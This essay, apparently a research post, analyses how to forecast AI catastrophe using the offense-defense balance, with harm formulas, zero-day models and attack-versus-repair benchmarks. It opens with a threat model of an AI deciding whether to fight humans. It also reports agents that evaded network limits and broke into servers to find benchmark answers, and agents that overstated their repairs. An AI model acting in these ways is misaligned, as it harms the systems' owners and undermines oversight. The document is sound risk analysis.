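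If the humans' chance of winning fell only from 80 to 20 percent, fighting now would be worth 128 and waiting could be worth up to 136, so a deal would be possible. The size and speed of the change therefore matter more than whether attack is generally easy. Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, since a vastly stronger system would have almost no reason to bargain with us.

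*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the same situation as a security dilemma with two stable outcomes. In one, people leave the AI system running and it cooperates, while in the other, each side attacks because it expects to be attacked. This is close to Jervis's question of whether it is better to strike first, and data on six centuries of war deaths don't help answer that question for a new kind of opponent.

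Fear of retaliation might still restrain an AI system for a while. As long as it depends on people to run power plants, repair data centers and make chips, killing them would destroy what keeps it working. Tabarrok's explanation, that attackers have something of their own to defend, would then apply to AI systems much as it does to states. It would stop applying once machines could do that work, and people could not predict that change from a record of peace during the years of dependence.

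## Which indicators a forecast of AI catastrophe could use

A forecaster can split the risk from AI into the number of attempts to cause harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the three for each kind of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. If criminals make 200 attempts a year on hospital networks, 5 percent succeed, and each success causes $3 million in harm, the expected harm is $30 million a year.

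The offense-defense balance directly affects only *P*. If AI let the same criminals make 400 attempts, expected harm would double, although each attack would be as hard as before. A forecaster who saw only the losses might wrongly conclude that offense had become stronger.

When one successful attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one success matters more than the average success rate. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent over ten independent attempts and about 63 percent over 100. The forecast can therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts, even when defense has a large advantage.

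### What history offers for each part

| Part of the forecast | Historical indicators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Frequency of wars and of attempts at conquest | Covers states, which have different motives from terrorists or AI systems |
| Chance of success | Cost ratios, force ratios, length of sieges | Reflects skill and the choice of when to attack |
| Harm | Total deaths, including civilians | A few extreme wars dominate the record |

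Altman's list of attempted conquests is a better model for the first part than a list of wars, because it includes failures. But we can't use it to estimate how often an AI system would attack people on its own initiative. The closest evidence comes from accidents during testing. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes one from July 2026. OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were looking for the answers to a benchmark when they got around network restrictions and broke into OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

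A count of such incidents could become a base rate for attempts if it were corrected for the amount of testing, since a company that runs ten times as many tests will probably see more incidents. These agents were trying to get test answers, so their behavior is only indirect evidence about an AI system trying to do harm.

Military figures for an attack's chance of success are the hardest to apply to AI. We cannot use the length of a siege in 1708 to estimate how hard it is to break into a hospital's network. Forecasters can still use the method of comparing the effort on each side, recording how long the defense holds, and including the attacks that fail.

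### How published risk models treat the balance

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. It splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, which gives four factors instead of three. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure, which compares the risk when attackers use AI with a baseline in which they use little or none.

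Murray and colleagues drew the baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, but relied on judgment to estimate the effect of AI. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues also used estimates from language models simulating experts, which let them cover all nine kinds of attack. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

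The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the other factors have no upper limit. Still, the disagreement suggests that even a perfect measure of the offense-defense balance would leave much of the uncertainty.

Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. Most of their inputs are their own assumptions, and they offer the result as an illustration.

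Their model sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. About $49.7 billion of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they believe that defenders already use AI most effectively. They therefore tested what would happen if AI defenses removed part of this amount:

| Share of common attacks that AI defenses offset | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
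| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | about $18.3 billion |

So the assumption about defenders can change the answer by a factor of almost four. The total is also little evidence about catastrophe, because most of it consists of small frauds. Anterola and colleagues compare it with the $1 billion in damage that California law treats as catastrophic, but they point out that the law refers to a single incident, while their figure covers a whole year.

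Both models use historical data to set the starting level of risk, but neither uses the record of wars or sieges to estimate how AI will change it. Tabarrok's argument from stability would be a reason to expect *P* to change little, but neither model uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the balance qualitatively. It notes that tools for finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and it leaves open the question of how to steer the balance toward safety.

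Some companies set risk thresholds without accounting for defenders. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI defines its "High" level of cyber risk by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm. A model could meet a capability threshold while better defenses kept harm from rising.

### Contest success functions

To include defenders, a forecaster can use a contest success function. A simple one is:

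p = A / (A + bD)

*A* is the attacker's effort, *D* is the defender's, and *b* is the offense-defense balance, with a higher value favoring defense. If both sides make the same effort, *b* = 3 gives the attacker a 25 percent chance and *b* = 1 gives it 50 percent. (This is Trager's formula with the balance turned upside down, so his *m* equals 1/*b*.)

Under the formula, a forecast that ignores defenders' use of AI can overstate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose both sides start with equal efforts, the balance *b* stays at 3, and AI doubles the attacker's effective effort. That chance rises from 25 to 40 percent if the defender's effort doesn't change, but stays at 25 percent if AI doubles the defender's effort too.

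If success means an even chance of winning, *b* equals Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, because the attacker needs *b* times the defender's effort. A 90 percent chance requires nine times that effort, so with *b* = 3 the cost ratio would be 27. Two analysts who agree completely about a technology could therefore publish very different ratios if they define success differently.

Rearranging the formula lets a researcher estimate *b* from results:

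b = (A / D) × (1 − p) / p

In the battles in Helmbold and Khan's data, attackers won 58 percent of the time against forces of about equal size, which gives a *b* of 0.72. They won 74 percent of the time when they had more than three times the defender's troops, which gives a *b* above 1.05, so no single value fits both results. Generals' choices about when to attack could explain the difference, or the formula could be wrong for battles.

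### Why the balance can change with scale

The formula also assumes that only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so the attacker's chance of success is the same whether each side spends $1 million or $1 billion. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this is often false. In their models, as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

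Their clearest case is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. If the two sides search independently and neither spends more than it takes to find every flaw, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort.

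| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and the defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to exploit. Eventually the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker knows of few that the defender doesn't.

The same thing happens in their model of an invasion. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and the attacker needs a local advantage of two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker concentrates everything at one point and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, every point has half a unit defending it, and nothing gets through.

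A ratio of attacker's to defender's effort measured at one scale can therefore be badly wrong at another. In the example with 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to find one zero-day with 1.01 times the defender's effort when the defender has found one flaw, 0.04 times when the defender has found 50, and 1.01 times again when the defender has found 99. A forecaster who measured the ratio only at the first point would miss a 25-fold shift toward offense, and one who extrapolated from the first two points would wrongly expect offense to keep getting stronger.

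Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defense to be an exception to this pattern, getting harder as both sides buy more missiles. If nine of 100 missiles get past 200 interceptors, about 90 of 1,000 missiles will get past 2,000 interceptors. To prevent this, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors around the target, but interceptors that close together would get in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might work, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure.

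AI that makes flaws easier to find has much the same effect as more effort on both sides, so in this model it would help attackers at first and defenders in the end. Defenders may never find all the flaws, because programmers keep adding new ones. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they'll tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the extreme case where each side finds the same 50 flaws, the attacker has no zero-days instead of 25.

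### Indicators for cyber conflict

Cyberattacks are the best place to try measuring how AI changes the offense-defense balance, because they are common enough to supply data every month. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. For example, attackers choose when to strike, while defenders design the network and can monitor it. He then considered how AI might affect each argument, along with 48 other claims about the nature of cyber conflict.

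Lohn found 44 likely effects of AI on the offense-defense balance, but no single answer to which side it favors. Writers also use "the balance" to mean different things, including relative spending, the damage done, and how far a weak state can coerce a strong one. Lohn doubts that one definition could cover them all and thinks it is more useful to ask which way AI shifts each part of the balance.

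Spending is a particularly poor starting point. In earlier work, Lohn and his co-authors showed cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differed by six orders of magnitude, as large a gap as between $1,000 and $1 billion. Other measures are easier to collect:

| Indicator | Part of the forecast it informs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit a known flaw | Chance of success | Leaving out flaws that nobody exploits |
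| Time to patch | Chance of success | Counting a patch as finished when the vendor releases it |
| Cost per vulnerability found | Attempts and chance of success | The same tools help both sides |
| Losses | All three together | Changes in exposure and reporting |

The time to exploit and the time to patch are most useful together, because systems are exposed when attackers can exploit a flaw before users have installed the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes two attacks on unpatched systems in 2017. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack began. The credit agency Equifax missed one server when it patched a flaw announced on March 6. The intrusion began 68 days after the announcement, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice it.

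These cases also show why the release date of a patch is the wrong date to record. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that vendors met its deadline for fixing 96.9 percent of the zero-days it found. Many customers take much longer to install the fixes. In a government survey, only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

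There is some evidence that AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit a disclosed flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes how a researcher asked GPT-4 to study a patch and used the answer to attack systems that hadn't installed it. One of the paper's two authors exploited several serious flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the history of the code. Both models are now old. But these are individual cases, and a forecaster would need the same measurement every year for a fixed type of flaw.

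A measurement of the time to exploit has to include flaws that nobody exploits. Suppose attackers exploit ten of 100 new flaws, with a median delay of five days. A report based on those ten would give a time to exploit of five days, although 90 percent of the flaws never led to an attack. If AI then let attackers exploit 40 of every 100 flaws, with a median delay of ten days, the indicator would appear to improve even though the danger had grown.

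The cost of finding a vulnerability will probably fall for everyone, so the difference between the two sides' costs is more informative than either cost alone. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in patches they submit to software projects. Attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defenses caught only around 62 percent of the malicious patches. As with drones and interceptors, this compares prices for one tactic, and it leaves out how much an attacker gains from the patches that get through.

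Losses come closest to measuring outcomes, but the totals are very rough. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of reported losses in 2024 from about 860,000 complaints, or roughly $19,000 each. The $500 billion estimate that Anterola and colleagues used is about 30 times as large. It covers the whole world and includes spending on defense, so the total could rise because companies bought better protection, even if attacks did less damage.

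Losses are also a poor guide to the resources attackers used or what they gained. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion of damage, about 16,000 times the roughly $250,000 that its ransom account received. A forecast of the worst possible attack based on what criminals can earn would have been far too low.

### AI attacking and repairing the same software

Laboratory tests can measure both sides' abilities before the effects appear in losses. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 completed it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in six of ten. With so few tries, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The network is also the same in every test, so the results track growth in *A* but not in *D*.

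Heldt and colleagues tested both sides. They gave AI agents the same 209 publicly known memory flaws to exploit and to repair.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two models were better at attacking than at repairing. GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly better at repairing, mainly because it was a weaker attacker, though the difference could be chance. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. It would be worrying if later models showed the same pattern, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

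Heldt and colleagues also used five pieces of software with flaws whose solutions were not public, so that the agents could not have already seen the answers. Repair scores were higher in two of these and attack scores in three. In a separate set of cryptography tasks, agents generally did better at repair. Attack and repair are scored by different criteria, so a small gap between the scores doesn't mean much. But which score is higher changes from one kind of software to another, and this supports Lohn's view that there is no single answer.

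The most useful result for anyone counting patches is that another attack worked in 92 of the 524 tests (about 18 percent) in which the original attack no longer did. Some of these tests covered unfinished repairs. In another experiment, an attacking agent that could read the defender's changes won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because the attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program. The agents also judged their own work poorly. Of the 12 repairs they described as complete in the nonpublic tasks, nine failed to earn full marks.

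Defenders can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program can't fail in a particular way, rather than finding and repairing flaws one at a time. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. In the process, Claude found bugs that people had missed for years.

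This is strong evidence that AI can also greatly reduce the effort that defense takes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof has the same effect as finding and fixing every flaw of one type on the list, however many the program might have had. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only 239 ways of feeding data into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of chip and operating system. They also show only that a program won't crash, not that it will keep out unauthorized users.

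The share of widely used software with such proofs would be a good indicator, since it would show how close defenders are to saturation. It would have to count the versions people run, because a proof about a library's new version doesn't protect a hospital that uses a ten-year-old one.

### Which part of defense is slowest

Defenders can lose if they are slow at one step of their work, even if they are very fast at the others. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply for as long as a flaw stays open. In one version of the model, the number of attacks stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than defenders patch them.

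Suppose that, on a common scale, attackers multiply at a rate of 5, and defenders discover flaws at 8 and patch them at 6. Attacks stay under control. AI then doubles the attackers' rate to 10 and quadruples the patching rate to 24, while discovery stays at 8. Although patching has improved more than attacking, attacks now grow without limit because discovery is too slow. A forecaster who tracked only the time to patch would have wrongly expected attacks to stay under control.

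Speeding up both sides equally still leads to more attacks. If every process in such a system runs four times as fast, the typical number of open flaws stays the same, but four times as many attacks happen each year. The result is worse if only attackers speed up. In an example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), attackers use AI and defenders don't, and the rate of attacks rises more than sixfold, from 2.06 to 13.23 per unit of time.

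Finding software flaws may now be faster than patching them. Anthropic (2026) runs a public dashboard of the flaws Claude finds in open-source software, with separate counts of how many it has reported, how many maintainers have acknowledged and how many they have patched. Anthropic notes that maintainers are receiving more reports than before. Reports rising much faster than patches would be an early warning, since attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws.

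Raw counts of bug reports can exaggerate how many bugs AI is finding. Three of the dashboard's totals fell from October to November 2026 because Anthropic had found that many of its reports were duplicates and had withdrawn some others.

### Biology

Large biological attacks are too rare to provide this kind of outcome data. As with the extreme weapons that states never built, the absence of attacks doesn't rule out a fairly high risk. It also doesn't show whether the attacks were hard to carry out or few people tried.

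Anterola and colleagues applied their three-part formula to biology and decided that there was too little evidence to give a number. A biological attack has several stages, all of which must succeed. Some depend mostly on knowledge, which chatbots can supply and most AI tests measure, while others depend on materials and practical skill.

Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the stages that need knowledge from 20 to 80 percent. If the chance of getting through the practical stages is 1 percent, the overall chance rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, the overall chance rises from 0.02 to 0.08 percent. AI quadruples the risk in both cases, but the forecasts differ tenfold, and there are no outcomes to check them against. Anterola and colleagues add that an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage, so a model that includes only one will underestimate the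 risk.

Data on defense are easier to get because natural outbreaks test it. Researchers can measure how long it takes to notice a new disease and to produce a vaccine. In 2020, regulators authorized the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A much shorter delay would be good evidence that defense was improving. It wouldn't show whether offense or defense had the advantage, because an attacker, unlike a natural outbreak, can choose where to release a pathogen and try to make it evade the vaccine.

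### Combining many balances

A forecaster with good figures for banks, hospitals, power grids and disease would still have to combine them into one forecast. The Course Correct argues that the most important misconception about the offense-defense balance is that there is only one. Each pair of opponents has its own balance for each possible goal, and there is no agreed way to combine these balances.

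The method used to combine balances can reverse the result. In the essay's example, a country has a compound balance (the product of the figures for the two directions of attack) of 3 with one neighbor, which favors defense, and 0.02 with another, which strongly favors offense. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.24 and favors offense, but the ordinary average is 1.51 and favors defense. The essay also discusses giving more weight to the conflicts that would do the most harm, or checking whether any conflict favors offense enough for a rogue AI system to exploit it.

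For forecasting catastrophe, the last two ideas seem better than any simple average. An attacker that can choose its target will look for the weakest defense, and strong defenses elsewhere don't make up for that weakness.

Another solution is to keep the balances separate and add up the expected harm from each kind of attack, as Anterola and colleagues do. This avoids averaging quantities that have little in common, but it treats the attacks as unrelated when one often leads to another. For instance, criminals may steal a password by phishing and then use it to hold a company's files for ransom.

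Adding up also goes wrong if attackers switch targets. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on banks, of which 10 percent succeed, and 200 on hospitals, of which 20 percent succeed. Each success costs $1 million, so expected losses are $100 million for banks and $40 million for hospitals. Banks then improve their defenses and cut the success rate to 2 percent. If nobody switches targets, total losses fall from $140 million to $60 million. If 800 of the attempts on banks move to hospitals, losses are $4 million for banks and $200 million for hospitals. The total rises to $204 million, even though the banks' defenses improved and the hospitals' got no worse.
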